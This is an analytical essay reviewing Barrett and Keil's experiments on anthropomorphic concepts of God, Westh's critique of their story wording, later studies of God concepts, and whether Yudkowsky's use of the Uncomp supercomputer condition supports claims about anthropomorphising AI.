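The statement that God heard the prayer of the woman in the cave was already doubtful evidence of a human-like idea of God. It is more doubtful when Uncomp replaces God, because the woman then calls aloud in a cave lined with sensors that work roughly like ears. A student who assumed that Uncomp heard her could have been reasoning from the description, without thinking of how humans hear. The same problem affects the statement that God was pleased by "seeing" a girl put a baby bird back in its nest.

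According to the description, Uncomp can also understand what people do without seeing or hearing them, which complicates this defence. Uncomp might have learned of the woman's distress by reading her mind. But it is at least as natural to guess that Uncomp heard her, and a reader can guess this without misunderstanding what kind of thing Uncomp is.

Removing these two items would probably not change the overall result much. If every student had accepted both, accuracy on the other 18 would still be only about 55%. The effect would be larger if more items had the same fault, but the article prints only a sample of the items.

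### Feelings supplied in advance

The experiment measured only one kind of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human-like limits. In *Sorting through, and sorting out, anthropomorphism in CSR*, a review of research in the cognitive science of religion (CSR), Hodge (2018) separates such limits from human-like minds, social relationships and bodies. Hodge counts emotions and the ability to judge right from wrong as parts of a human-like mind.

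Uncomp was described as having something like both of these, in its programs for emotions and ethics, and as having a benevolent purpose. A student who thought of it as a machine with emotions would therefore have been right.

The programs made sense in a control condition, because the stories gave God feelings and Uncomp had to be able to take God's place in them. But because of the programs, the study could not detect whether students would wrongly attribute human feelings to a machine. Yudkowsky's summary leaves out the emotions program. To test whether people make this mistake, an experimenter would have to describe a machine that has no emotions, tell stories without giving its reasons for acting, and see whether people remember it as pleased, angry or kind.

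## Did people bring the human-like God with them, or did the stories supply it?

The Uncomp study did not show how many of the errors came from the students' own idea of God and how many came from the wording of the stories. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the errors coming from the students, because people carry their habits of thought from one subject to another, while the wording of eight short stories affects only their readers. Barrett and Keil tried to solve this problem in Study 2, but Westh argues that they failed.

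### Printed stories and no time limit

Study 2 also tested whether the students in Study 1 had understood the stories correctly and only later distorted them in memory. Barrett and Keil gave 81 college students printed copies of the stories and the recall items. The students could look back at a story while answering, take as long as they needed and change their answers.

Barrett and Keil randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read the stories about God. If these students still made errors with the text in front of them, bad memory could not be the cause.

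A second group was told to think of God as "radically different from a human" and then read the same stories. Barrett and Keil reasoned that a sharp fall in errors would show that students tend to think of God as human-like.

For a third group, they replaced God with three invented "super-agents" from another dimension, named Mog, Beebo and Swek. A printed sheet described their powers. Mog has no location, and its senses never fail or blend together. Beebo also has no location and can do any number of tasks at once. Swek is never distracted and can know what is going on without using senses. If the wording of the stories forced readers to picture a human-like character, they should make as many errors about these beings as about God.

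The sheet might have given this group an unfair advantage by reminding them of the right properties. A fourth group therefore rated how strongly they agreed that God has the same properties, and then read the stories about God. If only the reminder mattered, these students should have done as well as the super-agents group.

The last group read about Superman, who has extraordinary powers but is otherwise very much like a human. This group's results showed whether students treated God differently from such a character.

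| Main character and preparation | Students analysed | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | 16 | 46.1% |
| God, "radically different from a human" | 16 | 55.9% |
| God, no special preparation | 16 | 62.2% |
| God, after a survey of God's properties | 14 | 76.6% |
| Super-agents, with printed descriptions | 17 | 92.5% |

### Which differences were significant

The super-agents group did significantly better than each of the other four groups. The only other significant difference was between the survey group and the Superman group.

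Barrett and Keil compared every group with every other, ten comparisons in all. With that many, a difference could easily look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction that lowers the threshold for each p-value from .05 to .005. This is good practice, but it makes real differences easy to miss in groups of about 16.

Barrett and Keil overstated their results when they wrote that students treated God no differently from Superman unless the survey had prepared them. God scored 16 percentage points higher than Superman (p of about .07 for that comparison alone), and the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from roughly zero to 34 points. The survey group scored 14 points higher than the plain God group, a difference that would have passed the usual 5% test on its own (p of about .04).

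Superman's score is also a useful benchmark. He has a body and has to travel from one rescue to the next, so a student who assumes he had left the cave before the woman woke up is picturing him correctly. God's score is about a third of the way from Superman's to the super-agents'. On average, then, students seem to have thought of God as less limited than Superman but far more limited than the three super-agents they had just read about.

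### Barrett and Keil's reading of the results

Barrett and Keil concluded that people form the human-like picture of God while reading or hearing a story, since students with the text in front of them still made the errors. They also concluded that the stories do not make the errors inevitable. The super-agents group got 85.6% of the God items and 92.6% of the base items right, a difference of only about one and a half items. This was the only group in which some students made mistakes about the plain facts but none about the super-agents.

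If readers can avoid the errors when they keep a being's properties in mind, students who really think of God as unlimited should be able to avoid them too. Most students made the errors, and Barrett and Keil inferred that these students had brought their own human-like idea of God to the stories.

Barrett and Keil relied heavily on the survey group for this inference. On average, its members agreed with 80% of the seven important properties, yet they made many more errors than the super-agents group. The researchers called this "strong evidence" that students were applying their own human-like concept of God.

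One problem is that some of the students had rejected some of the properties. A student who believes that God can be distracted does not contradict herself by picturing a distracted God. Barrett and Keil checked whether students who agreed with more properties made fewer errors, and found almost no correlation (0.131). But with 14 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.6.

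Westh also objects that a description has more force than a list of questions. Being told that Mog has no location settles the matter, while being asked whether God has one leaves it open. The instructions were also firmer for students given the sheet, who were asked to try to keep the super-agents' characteristics in mind. The survey group was told only that they could use their ratings if they wished. The 16-point gap between the two groups may therefore partly reflect how firmly each was told what to assume.

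Telling students to think of God as radically different from a human had no detectable benefit. Those students scored slightly lower than students given no instruction. Barrett and Keil took this as a sign that the stories had little influence either. That does not follow, because readers can ignore a vague instruction and still respond to the wording of a story. Barrett and Keil had also planned to treat a sharp fall in errors as evidence that students lean towards a human-like God, so they could have counted either result in their favour.

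The instruction may have failed because it did not tell students how God differs from a human. Someone can imagine an invisible, immortal spirit that still answers prayers one at a time. The survey and the sheet named particular limits, and both groups scored higher. This fits Dacey's conclusion that specific contrary information works better than a general demand to be unbiased.

### "Though" and "before long"

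Westh circulated his critique in December 2006 and stated in its abstract that the data do not support the conclusions other scholars had drawn from them. He mainly argues that small words in the stories imply a God with human limits, so readers who picture such a God are only following the text.

Westh's best example comes from the story of the boy in the river, which says that *though* God was answering another prayer in another part of the world, God responded to the boy *before long*. The word "though" presents the quick response as surprising given the other prayer. Westh argues that it is surprising only if God is in one place and needs time to travel. The phrase "before long" adds to the effect, and he thinks "after a while" or "three minutes later" would have been more neutral.

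"Though" would also make sense without travel, if God were everywhere but could attend to only one prayer at a time. But that is also a human limit, so the wording still suggests a human-like God. In Westh's words, students "anthropomorphize God because they are competent language users".

The crossword story contains an even clearer case. God is helping an angel with a crossword puzzle when a woman lost in a forest prays, and God comforts her and shows her a path out. The story ends with God helping the angel finish the puzzle. Barrett and Keil marked students wrong for agreeing that God finished helping the angel after answering the woman's prayer. But readers normally assume that a story tells events in order, and this one puts the end of the puzzle last. Even a God who worked on both tasks at once could have finished the puzzle after answering the prayer. A student with the printed story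 in front of her has good reason to answer "yes", whatever she believes about God.

Westh also points to verbs such as "enjoyed", "watched" and "listened". He cites Keil's own earlier work showing how much children infer from a single word: preschoolers who hear that "the Wug is asleep" conclude that a Wug could also be hungry, and that it would make no sense for a Wug to last two minutes. "God enjoyed the smell" might similarly lead adults to place God among familiar creatures.

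This part of the critique is weaker because the verbs imply only that God has a mind, and a mind need not be in one place or attend to one thing at a time. Many believers hold that an unlimited God listens to them and is pleased by what they do.

The super-agents are a harder test of Westh's explanation, because their stories kept the suggestive wording and yet readers made few errors. He answers that readers weigh all the cues they have and choose the idea of the character that fits best. The super-agents' readers had a sheet that ruled out human limits, and it outweighed the wording of the stories. This explains the result, but it also gives Barrett and Keil some support. Most students had said, in Study 1A and in the survey, that God lacks these limits. If they had applied that belief as firmly as other students applied the sheet, it should have outweighed the wording too.

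### Does mental effort push people towards a human-like God?

Barrett offered a broader explanation in his 1999 account of theological correctness. He argued that, in both religion and ordinary thinking, the demands of a task largely determine which version of a concept people use. For quick inferences, he argued, they use a simple version that consists mostly of intuitive knowledge.

Barrett and Keil had already suggested in 1996 that this intuitive knowledge might include expectations about physical objects and minds. People expect a physical object to be in one place and to move along a continuous path. They may also expect a mind to do and attend to one thing at a time. A God who fits these expectations is easier to follow through a story than one who is timeless and everywhere.

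The idea became popular among researchers who study religion as a product of ordinary human thinking. Westh quotes the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who wrote that the recall test puts people under "cognitive pressure" and that they fall back on the human-like God when a task requires fast access. Westh objects that participants in Studies 2 and 3, and in a later study of Hindus, had unlimited time and the printed stories but still made the errors. He concludes that neither hurry nor limited memory can be the cause.

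He is right that they cannot be the whole cause, but he goes too far in writing that removing the time pressure made no significant difference. Adjusted accuracy for God rose from 45.1% in the control group of Study 1 to 62.2% in Study 2. That 17-point rise is slightly larger than the gap between God and Uncomp, which Barrett and Keil treated as real. It counted as non-significant in Study 2 only because of the strict threshold, and the published figures imply a p-value of about .03 for this comparison alone. The two groups came from different samples, so other differences between them may have affected the result. Still, print and extra time probably removed some of the errors and left many.

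Barrett made the opposite overstatement in 1999 when he wrote, in a sentence Westh quotes, that the errors disappeared once the mental demands were "grossly simplified". The errors nearly disappeared in the super-agents group, but the three groups that read about God kept making them, even though they had the same printed stories and unlimited time. The simpler task therefore cannot explain why the super-agents group did so much better.

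A defender of Barrett could reply that the printed descriptions also made the task easier, because students did not have to recall the super-agents' properties. That would save the theory, but "mental demand" would then include the effort of recalling and applying an unfamiliar idea. The theory would be hard to distinguish from Westh's view that students used whatever information was in front of them.

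Westh also doubts that stories are more demanding than a questionnaire about God, because four-year-olds tell stories without formal teaching, while abstract discussion develops late and depends on education. He admits that this argument is crude. It doesn't account for the difference between following a story about a lifeguard and following one about a rescuer who has no location and never has to finish one task before starting another. Students answering a questionnaire have to recognise God's properties one by one, but they don't have to work out what those properties imply for a boy stuck between two rocks.

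Westh suggests that how human-like a god seems depends more on the kind of speech or writing than on effort. In the myths of the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania, the god EnkAi is fully human-like and once lived among people, but in their hymns EnkAi is the sky, the earth or another part of nature. The Babylonian and Assyrian god Girra was fire itself in rituals but human-like in narratives. These cases show that religions can picture a god differently for different purposes, without anyone having to think fast. But they concern traditions and texts, so they cannot show what an individual reader imagines.

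### What readers added on their own

The best evidence that the stories didn't supply everything comes from Study 3, in which participants added human limits while retelling the stories. Westh replies that these participants had read the same suggestive wording. He points to one participant who took the river story to suggest a God who hears one prayer at a time, and compared this God to Santa Claus delivering toys to every house in one night. This participant was clearly trying to work out what the author meant.

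Other additions are harder to trace to the text. In one story, God looks at a colourful rock on a dirt road in Australia, and a participant wrote that God "looked down from heaven". The story does not place God in heaven or above the rock. In another story, a broken sewer fills a restaurant with a stench, the chef complains that he can no longer smell his cooking, and God understands his disappointment. One participant wrote that "they could no longer enjoy the meal", so in this version the stench affects God as well as the chef.

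These participants brought something of their own to the stories. They may have learned it from prayers, paintings and everyday speech, which teach people that God looks down from heaven. It need not be the simple concept that, in Barrett's theory, the mind produces under strain.

Differences between people who hear the same stories also suggest that people bring a human-like God with them. Barrett and Keil cite an earlier study by Barrett and VanOrman that used the same method. Christians who used images of God in worship gave more human-like answers than Christians who did not. The wording of the stories cannot explain this difference, because both groups heard the same stories. It could still explain why the average number of errors was high in both groups.

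### Why the super-agents did so much better than Uncomp

Adjusted accuracy was 59.9% for Uncomp and 92.5% for the super-agents. The two tests differed in many other ways, so this gap does not by itself show that people can imagine a spirit without human limits but not a machine. Barrett and Keil had raised a similar possibility when they wondered whether students would have coped better with a being outside nature.

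| | Uncomp (Study 1B) | Super-agents (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | On tape | In print, in view throughout |
| Time to answer | About two seconds per item | No limit, and students could change answers |
| Delay before the items | Three unrelated questions after each story | None reported |
| Description | Read aloud twice before the stories | In print, in view throughout |
| Check on understanding | Seven-question quiz | None reported |
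| Number of characters | One, with a long description | Three, with short descriptions |
| Kind of thing | A physical machine on a future earth | Beings from another dimension |
| Location | Covers the earth, but "not anywhere in particular" | None for Mog and Beebo; optional for Swek |
| Perception | Through sensors | Unlimited senses for Mog; senses optional for Swek |
| Attention | Can do many things at once | Explicitly unlimited for all three |
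| Emotions | Has a program for them | None mentioned |
| Items about location | Two left out of the analysis | No omission reported |
| Students | 15 | 17 |

The table shows relevant differences between the two sets of descriptions, although Westh writes that they were similar in all relevant respects. The super-agents' sheet nearly gives students the answers. For example, one story tests whether students assume that a loud jet stops the main character from hearing two birds. According to the sheet, Mog can take in several sounds without their blending or competing. Uncomp's description has no such statement, so students had to work out for themselves whether a jet would drown out birdsong for a network of sensors that hear roughly as people do. A sensible person might decide that it would.

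The change to print and unlimited time could also account for much of the gap. If it had raised Uncomp's score by the same 17 points as God's, Uncomp would have reached about 77%, almost the same as the survey group's score. The remaining 15 points or so could come from the sheet, the nature of the beings or any of the other differences. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody knows whether print would have helped as much with Uncomp. Barrett and Keil could have tested this by giving another group the Uncomp stories in print, with the machine's description beside them, but they don't report doing so.

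Their general discussion makes the contrast even less clear. They group the super-agents with God, Uncomp and Superman as characters that the "overwhelming majority" of participants understood in human-like terms, but they had earlier called the remaining errors about the super-agents negligible.

### The test that Westh proposed

In a footnote, Westh describes an experiment that could help settle the dispute. Some people would read the original stories, and others would read the same stories without the wording that suggests human limits. The river story, for instance, would lose "though" and "before long". If Westh is right, the second group should make significantly fewer errors about God. He still expects some errors, because other features of stories probably also encourage a human-like picture of God.

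If the revised wording made little difference, Barrett and Keil's explanation would be much stronger. The researchers would also have to rewrite some recall items, such as the one about when God finished the crossword puzzle, because a reader can agree with it without imagining God with any human limits.

No one appears to have published this test. About 600 works had cited Barrett and Keil by early 2024, and none has a title that refers to such a comparison, although a work could include one without saying so in its title. The broader question is also still open. In *The cognitive science of religion*, White, Barrett and colleagues (2025) list the relationship between theological correctness and popular religious ideas among the topics on which new evidence has led researchers to contest, support or revise their theories.

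Chilcott's *Relations between Gauḍīya Vaiṣṇava Devotional Practices and Implicit and Explicit Anthropomorphic Reasoning* used the story method with 184 devotees of the Hindu god Krishna in West Bengal. He expected those who took part in more devotional practices, which aim at a personal relationship with Krishna, to give more human-like answers, but they gave slightly fewer. Chilcott suggests that the tradition teaches newcomers about Krishna's nonhuman side, which gives them other knowledge to reason from. The result is another sign that readers' own ideas affect their answers. However, the study compared devotees with one another, so it cannot show how many of the errors came from the stories' wording.

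## Have later studies of God concepts borne the finding out?

Westh's objection concerns the wording of a few short stories, so it does not apply to experiments that do not use them. Since 1996 psychologists have timed believers' judgements of statements about God, asked people which human traits God has, and scanned people's brains while they prayed. This work is good independent support for the idea that a human-like concept of God persists alongside the doctrinal one. It does not show that the human-like concept takes over as often as it seemed to in the story-recall task.

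### Stories for Hindu readers

The closest thing to a repeat of the original experiment took place in northern India. Barrett (1998), in *Cognitive constraints on the Hindu concepts of the divine*, gave Hindu residents a questionnaire about the attributes of Brahman, Shiva, Vishnu or Krishna, and also gave them stories to read at their own pace. As in America, the gods they described on the questionnaire differed strikingly from those they seemed to have in mind while reading.

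The result makes it unlikely that the mismatch is peculiar to American students or to the God of the Bible. Hodge names Brahman as a god to whom theology gives no human traits, but Hindus commonly picture Shiva and Krishna with human-like bodies, so a devotee who imagines Krishna in one place may be following tradition. Barrett compared the stories with what people themselves had said about the god, which makes the mismatch harder to dismiss as a difference between doctrines. The study still leaves Westh's objection unresolved, because it used the same kind of story.

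When Chilcott and the psychologist Raymond Paloutzian studied Krishna devotees in West Bengal, education and age predicted the answers best. Religious practice came third and was only weakly linked to the answers (a standardised coefficient of 0.16).

Other research on Hindus supports the recall method's assumption that people's memory for statements about a god depends on their own idea of that god. *Are Hindu Representations of the Divine Prototypically Structured?* describes four studies of which features people consider central to the gods. Both students and other adults listed "God is love" most often and rated it most central. A feature's centrality also affected what people later recalled and recognised. These studies did not test whether people imagine gods as having human limits, but they make it more plausible that memory errors can reveal a person's idea of a god.

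### Judging statements against the clock

In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) asked Christians to read single statements on a screen and press a key for "true" or "false" as quickly and accurately as they could. The task had no story and no gaps to fill. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with Christian theology.

The researchers wrote 52 statements in groups of four. Within each group, two statements have the same answer whether the reader is thinking of a person or of the God of doctrine. The other two are conflicting statements, on which intuitions about persons give one answer and doctrine the opposite. One group concerned God's presence everywhere:

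| Statement | Intuition about persons | Christian doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| God is able to be at my church and at other churches | True | True |
| God is never at my church nor is He at other churches | False | False |
| God is at my church when He is not at other churches | True | False |
| God is at all times at my church and at other churches | False | True |

A reader who thinks of God only as doctrine describes should find all four about equally easy. If she also has a human-like idea of God, she will be inclined towards the wrong answer on the conflicting statements, so she should make more mistakes on them or take longer to answer.

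This happened with 127 Christians recruited online, whose average age was 41. They were slower and less accurate on conflicting statements both about God's mind, such as whether God has false beliefs, and about God's place in the physical world. The accuracy data were more than 300 times as likely if the two kinds of statement really differed as if they did not. The delay was more than twice as long for the physical statements as for the mental ones.

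In a preregistered replication, nineteen students in Hawaii correctly answered 96.5% of the ordinary statements about God's mind and 87.9% of the conflicting ones. For the physical statements, the figures were 94.9% and 90.0%. Even on the conflicting statements, which were designed to trip them up, the students were wrong only about one time in nine, whereas students in the 1996 recall task were wrong on most of the God items.

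Much of this gap probably comes from the task. The participants knew that the questions were about theology, and that is when theological correctness should be strongest. Human-like errors turn up even then, which is impressive. But the experiment measures how much a human-like concept interferes when someone is trying to use the doctrinal one, so it cannot show how often that person would use the human-like concept if nobody had mentioned doctrine.

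The high scores also fit poorly with the theory that people fall back on a human-like God whenever they have to think fast. These students were trying to answer quickly but still gave the doctrinal answer about nine times in ten. Hurrying does not seem to be enough to bring out the human-like concept unless something else, such as a story, makes it useful.

Part of the difference comes from who remained in the sample. The researchers excluded anyone whose overall score was no better than chance, 36 of the 470 people in their four experiments, while Barrett and Keil had no such rule. Someone who answered every statement as though God were a human would get all the ordinary statements right and all the conflicting ones wrong, and so score exactly half. The rule therefore removed people who consistently thought of God as human-like. That lowers the error rate, but it also makes the remaining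 errors better evidence of a conflict within one person.

### Is it the wording again?

To check whether the conflicting statements were just harder sentences, Barlev and colleagues changed "God" to "my priest" in 36 of the 52 statements and gave the full set to 69 churchgoers. With a priest as the subject, the conflicting statements were no longer harder. Among the physical statements, accuracy even tended to be slightly higher on the conflicting ones. The grammar had stayed the same, so it cannot explain why people had more trouble with the conflicting statements about God.

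In this check, people showed no delay for priests on the statements about the mind that the researchers could reword. This result is uninformative, because people had shown no delay for God on those statements either. The comparison of errors doesn't have this problem.

Unfamiliar ideas may still account for some of the effect. One conflicting statement is that God can occupy the physical space inside a boulder, and the correct answer is "true". The same statement about a priest is just as strange, but its correct answer is "false", and strangeness makes a false statement easier to reject. People may hesitate over the statement about God partly because they have to agree with something they don't hear in church. This explanation works less well for the statements about God's beliefs, which are less strange.

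In another experiment, 219 Christians judged statements about God, the Holy Spirit or Jesus. For all three, they made more errors and took longer when the statements conflicted with human intuitions. The result for Jesus is hard to interpret, since Christians believe that he had a human body. The Holy Spirit is a better test, because Christians tend to picture it as the least person-like member of the Trinity.

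Long experience does not remove the effect. The Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like* describes an earlier study by Barlev's group, with participants aged 18 to 87. Most had grown up Roman Catholic, and 85% considered themselves moderately or very religious. Barlev and colleagues report that the interference persisted in believers with a lifetime of religious practice, though it should have been weaker in the oldest participants if the human-like idea fades as people get used to the abstract one. The effect is therefore not limited to students who have thought little about God.

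### Prayer in a brain scanner

In *How children and adults represent God's mind*, Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) discuss the story experiments alongside brain scans, opinion surveys and research on children. They distinguish explicit ideas of God, which people profess, from implicit ones, which arise without deliberation and which people often cannot report. They acknowledge that the 1996 stories may have primed readers to think of a human-like God, and they look for evidence without that flaw.

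In one study they cite, Danish Christians lay in a scanner while they recited the Lord's Prayer, prayed in their own words, recited a nursery rhyme or told Santa Claus what they wished for. Brain regions associated with reasoning about other people's minds were most active when they prayed in their own words. Heiphetz and colleagues would not expect this if people's implicit idea of God matched their explicit one.

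That doesn't follow. Christians say openly that God listens to them and has intentions, and anyone who believes this has good reason to think about God's mind while talking to him. The scans suggest that people who pray treat God as someone who has a mind, but they aren't evidence about whether that mind can deal with two prayers at once.

Another team asked mainly religious participants about their own ideological beliefs, God's beliefs and other people's. Participants' own opinions correlated more strongly with those they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people. Thinking about God's beliefs also produced brain activity more like that for their own beliefs than thinking about another person's beliefs did. In a separate survey, liberal Christians expected a present-day Jesus to be more liberal than they were, and conservative Christians expected him to be more conservative.

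A belief about what is right is much closer to a motive than anything the 1996 stories tested, so these studies give some support to the idea that people base their picture of a nonhuman mind's values on their own values. Unlike the 1996 experiments, though, they don't show people contradicting their professed concept of God. A woman who assumes that God shares her view of abortion may well be projecting, but her assumption is consistent with the concept of God she professes.

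### A mind, but not a stomach

People are much more likely to attribute human mental traits to God than biological or physical ones. In *Theories of God*, Shtulman and Rattner (2018) asked 275 students at Occidental College in California twelve yes-or-no questions about God's traits. On average, the students attributed to God 2.4 of the four mental traits (dreams, sees, talks, thinks), 0.6 of the four biological ones (eats, grows, sleeps, sneezes), and 0.9 of the four physical ones (gets cold, gets wet, sits, stretches).

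Shtulman and Lindeman (2016), in *Attributes of God*, found the same preference in three studies. Participants were faster, more consistent and more confident when they attributed mental properties to God than when they attributed bodily ones. The pattern reversed when they denied that God had a property, and they hesitated more over the mental ones. Results were similar in mostly Christian and mostly Hindu samples. Shtulman and Lindeman concluded that people give God a mind by default and a body only after further thought.

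This seems to contradict the timed judgements, in which physical statements caused the longest delays, but the two teams asked about different things. Shtulman and Lindeman's bodily properties included bones, illness and weight, whereas Barlev's physical statements included where God is and whether God can be inside solid rock. It is easier to deny that God has bones than to keep in mind that God is never in one church rather than another. People may easily stop thinking of God as having a human body and still think that God must be in a particular place.

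Hodge objects that questions about organs and digestion underestimate how often people give supernatural beings bodies. We rarely imagine our friends' digestion either, yet we don't think of them as pure minds. Hodge would rather ask whether a dead relative smiles on seeing her family, or whether a goddess sheds a tear at needless suffering, since anyone who answers "yes" has imagined at least a face.

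The answers from Occidental College partly support this objection. The students attributed an average of only 1.5 of the eight bodily properties to God, yet 54% of them described God as having a physical appearance when Shtulman and Rattner asked open questions. Direct questions can therefore miss part of a human-like picture of God even when people are willing to describe it.

### How far people differ

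The number of human properties that Shtulman and Rattner's students attributed to God ranged from none to all twelve. Believers attributed an average of 4.6 and nonbelievers 2.8, so even people who reject God's existence have a partly human-like being in mind.

These differences extend to the rest of people's theology. Shtulman (2010), in *Theories of God*, divided 32 believers into those who gave God at least four of the properties and those who gave fewer. In the first group, 94% said that God has a physical appearance, compared with 19% of the second, and 69% said that God uses suffering to teach or punish, compared with 19%. Some people therefore believe, on reflection, in a human-like God, and an average error rate cannot distinguish them from people whose working concept conflicts with their beliefs.

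Findings differ on whether more religious people think of God as more human. In the studies by Shtulman and Lindeman, more religious participants gave God more human properties. But Shaman, Saide and Richert (2018) questioned 341 people for *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God* and found that the more religious ones gave God fewer human-like mental properties.

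The most likely explanation is that the two studies counted different things as human. Shtulman and Lindeman asked whether God has beliefs, desires and perceptions, while Shaman and colleagues asked about features that would distinguish a human from an all-knowing and all-powerful God, such as forgetting things. Devout people seem more willing than others to say that God has a mind, but less willing to say that this mind has human limits. The 1996 experiments measured limits, so a study that finds God "human-like" because people say God thinks does not confirm that they imagine God as easily distracted.

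Religious teaching also affects how human-like people's ideas of God are. In research that Shaman and colleagues review, Muslim parents were more certain than Protestant, Catholic or unaffiliated parents that God has no human limitations. Hindu adults were more likely than Protestants to give God bodily traits. If everyone does start with a human-like picture of God, later learning can move some people much further from it than others.

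It is less clear whether people who humanise God also humanise other things. Shaman and colleagues describe a questionnaire about how readily people attribute minds to animals, technology and spiritual beings. Answers about spiritual beings clustered separately from the rest. The questionnaire's designers thought those answers probably measured belief in spirits rather than anthropomorphism, so the separation is weak evidence that humanising God is distinct from humanising other things.

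### What still depends on the stories

The timed judgements are the best independent evidence for Barrett and Keil's main claim. They show that a contrary intuition can still influence people who know and accept a doctrine, at least for one of the limits in the original list, being in a particular place. But a delay does not show that people are unaware of the conflict, since they may hesitate because they have noticed it.

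The high error rate and most of the evidence about attention and the senses come from the stories. The timed experiments did include statements about God's listening to prayers, but making a doctrinal judgement about a statement is a different test from working out what happened in a story.

Barlev and colleagues replaced God with the Holy Spirit, Jesus and a priest, but not with a machine, so their results give no direct evidence about the supercomputer, Uncomp. Their technique would suit it well, though. An experimenter could teach people Uncomp's properties, write ordinary and conflicting statements about it, and see whether errors cluster on the conflicting ones. That would distinguish a human-like picture of Uncomp from mere confusion, which Study 1B could not do.

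### A human, a mind or any agent

Psychologists and anthropologists also disagree about which idea people draw on when they give God these traits. Guthrie, whose theory Barrett and Keil had considered, holds that it is their idea of a human being. As Westh explains, Guthrie thinks people favour this model because nothing matters more to humans than other humans. The habit produces many mistakes, but mistaking a boulder for a bear does little harm compared with missing a real bear, which can be fatal. Guthrie's examples range from seeing faces in the clouds to seeing natural disasters as divine punishment, so he would expect gods to have human bodies, language and social roles as well as minds.

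Boyer thinks that this is too broad. Hodge quotes him as saying that the mind is the only human feature people always project onto supernatural beings, and that they may leave out bodies, meals and families. Boyer adds that not all minds are human. The preference for mental properties fits his view well. Hodge replies that a god's body or social role is often what matters to worshippers, as with the winged horse Pegasus.

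Barrett himself moved away from a specifically human model. In the Hindu study, he wrote that gods are subject to the intuitions that govern all intentional agents, meaning anything that acts on goals. Barrett and Richert (2003), in *Anthropomorphism or preparedness*, then proposed an alternative to the old view that children think of God as a big human in the sky. On their account, which Heiphetz and colleagues explain in detail, children begin by assuming that agents have extraordinary abilities, so they have to learn that their mothers don't know everything but don't have to learn that God does.

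If this is right, people should find it natural to think of God as unlimited, and it is puzzling that adults in the 1996 experiments imagined him as so limited. A defender can reply that adults have spent decades among limited agents and so come to assume that God has similar limits. Studies of children test this more directly.

In the main experiment, children saw that a cracker box contained rocks. Five-year-olds said that a person who had not looked inside would expect crackers but that God would be less likely to make this mistake. Three-year-olds said that God would know the truth. This seems to support Barrett and Richert, but children of that age usually say that everyone would know, because they find it hard to imagine that others lack knowledge they have.

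Later experimenters therefore asked about things that the children did not know, and three- and four-year-olds often said that God did not know either. In another study, children heard about Ms. Smart, who knew "everything about everything". Preschoolers still often said that she would not know things such as the child's birthday, and only adults credited her with knowing more than experts about their own subjects. The evidence favours Heiphetz and colleagues' conclusion that children start by assuming that minds are limited and have to learn that God's is different.

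They also suggest how a human-like God could last into adulthood. People often estimate an unknown quantity by starting from a familiar one and adjusting, usually too little. Someone who starts from a human mind and adjusts upwards would imagine a God greater than a human but still too much like one. This would fit Study 2, in which God's score fell between Superman's and the super-agents'. Few experiments have tested the idea directly, for example by having people start from something other than a human.

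None of this shows that the starting point is specifically human. Four-year-olds in one of Barrett's studies thought that an ordinary dog would know as little as their mother about a hidden display. A dog can also be in only one place, and noise can stop it hearing a bird, so a student who assumes that God finished one prayer before starting the next may be drawing on what she knows about creatures in general more than on what she knows about humans. To show that people use a human template, researchers need to test traits that separate humans from other agents. Shaman and colleagues made a start by asking about abilities such as pretending. They found that mental, biological and physical traits all belonged to one overall dimension, meaning that people who gave God more of one kind tended to give him more of the others. That fits a template with a body as well as a mind, but animals have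 both.

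## Does the inference from these experiments to AI go through?

Later research supports the general idea behind Barrett and Keil's experiments, that people can describe a being in one way and picture it in another. This is not enough for Yudkowsky's argument, because he is writing about machines and worries mostly about what they will want. No published work appears to examine how he gets from the experiments to that worry.

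### Does the chapter report the study correctly?

Yudkowsky is right about the main findings. He also reports that students humanized Uncomp less than God, although this makes the study slightly less useful for his argument. But there are problems with some of his wording and with what he left out.

He writes that the students professed *belief* in a God without human limits. But Barrett and Keil asked them to answer as if God exists, and many were atheists or agnostics. This matters less for AI than it would for religion, because people who discussed superintelligent machines in 2008 were also describing something they had never met and might not expect to exist.

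His other wording also makes the study seem closer to his subject than it was. He describes Barrett and Keil's "super-computer" as "superintelligent", though its description gives it no special ability to reason. He calls the students' anthropomorphism "strong", though their scores were about what guessing would produce. He also concludes that people who "consciously believe" an AI is unlike a human still "visualize" it as human-like. Barrett and Keil do not report asking the students what they visualized, or whether they thought Uncomp was unlike a human. The description the students had learned gave this fictional machine programs for ethics and emotions, which made it somewhat like a human in those respects.

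Yudkowsky's omissions are more serious. He doesn't mention the super-agents of Study 2, so readers of the chapter learn that one group made human-like errors about a nonhuman agent, but not that another group, with printed descriptions to consult, almost entirely avoided them. He also leaves out Barrett and Keil's warning that Uncomp was no proper substitute for God. But later in the same article they wrote that the effect was not restricted to God, and gave Uncomp as their example, so he could reasonably think they agreed with him.

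Like Yudkowsky, Dacey simplifies the study. Dacey uses it as evidence of bias in thinking about animals, and writes that religious participants anthropomorphize God when asked to describe God or tell stories. But many participants were not religious, and when asked directly, participants described a God with hardly any human limits.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky moves from the experiments to AI in a single sentence. Spelled out, his argument needs five premises:

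1. People's working concept of something can contradict the concept they profess.
2. This happens with machines as well as with God.
3. People add human motives in this way, as well as human limits.
4. They still do so when they reason slowly and carefully.
5. The human-like expectations are wrong about AI.

If all five are true, people who sincerely say that AI is nothing like a human will still mistakenly expect it to behave like one.

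There is good evidence, including the timed judgements of Barlev and colleagues, that people's working concepts can contradict the ones they profess. But it doesn't show how common the contradiction is, and Yudkowsky writes about what "people" do without qualification. Some people believe on reflection in a human-like God, and a few students made hardly any errors.

### From God to machines

Uncomp is the only machine in these experiments, and the results for it are weak evidence of bias in how people imagine AI. Participants' confusion could explain the average score, and some of their supposed errors were reasonable guesses from the description.

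There are better reasons to expect the effect to carry over to AI. Barrett and Keil argue that the features of their stories that encourage people to picture God as human-like are probably also present in everyday talk about God and other agents. In 2008 most people knew advanced AI from films and novels, and even specialists discuss it through scenarios, which are short stories about what a machine does next. Because the experiments' memory test involved following a story, it resembles the way people think about future AI more than it might seem to.

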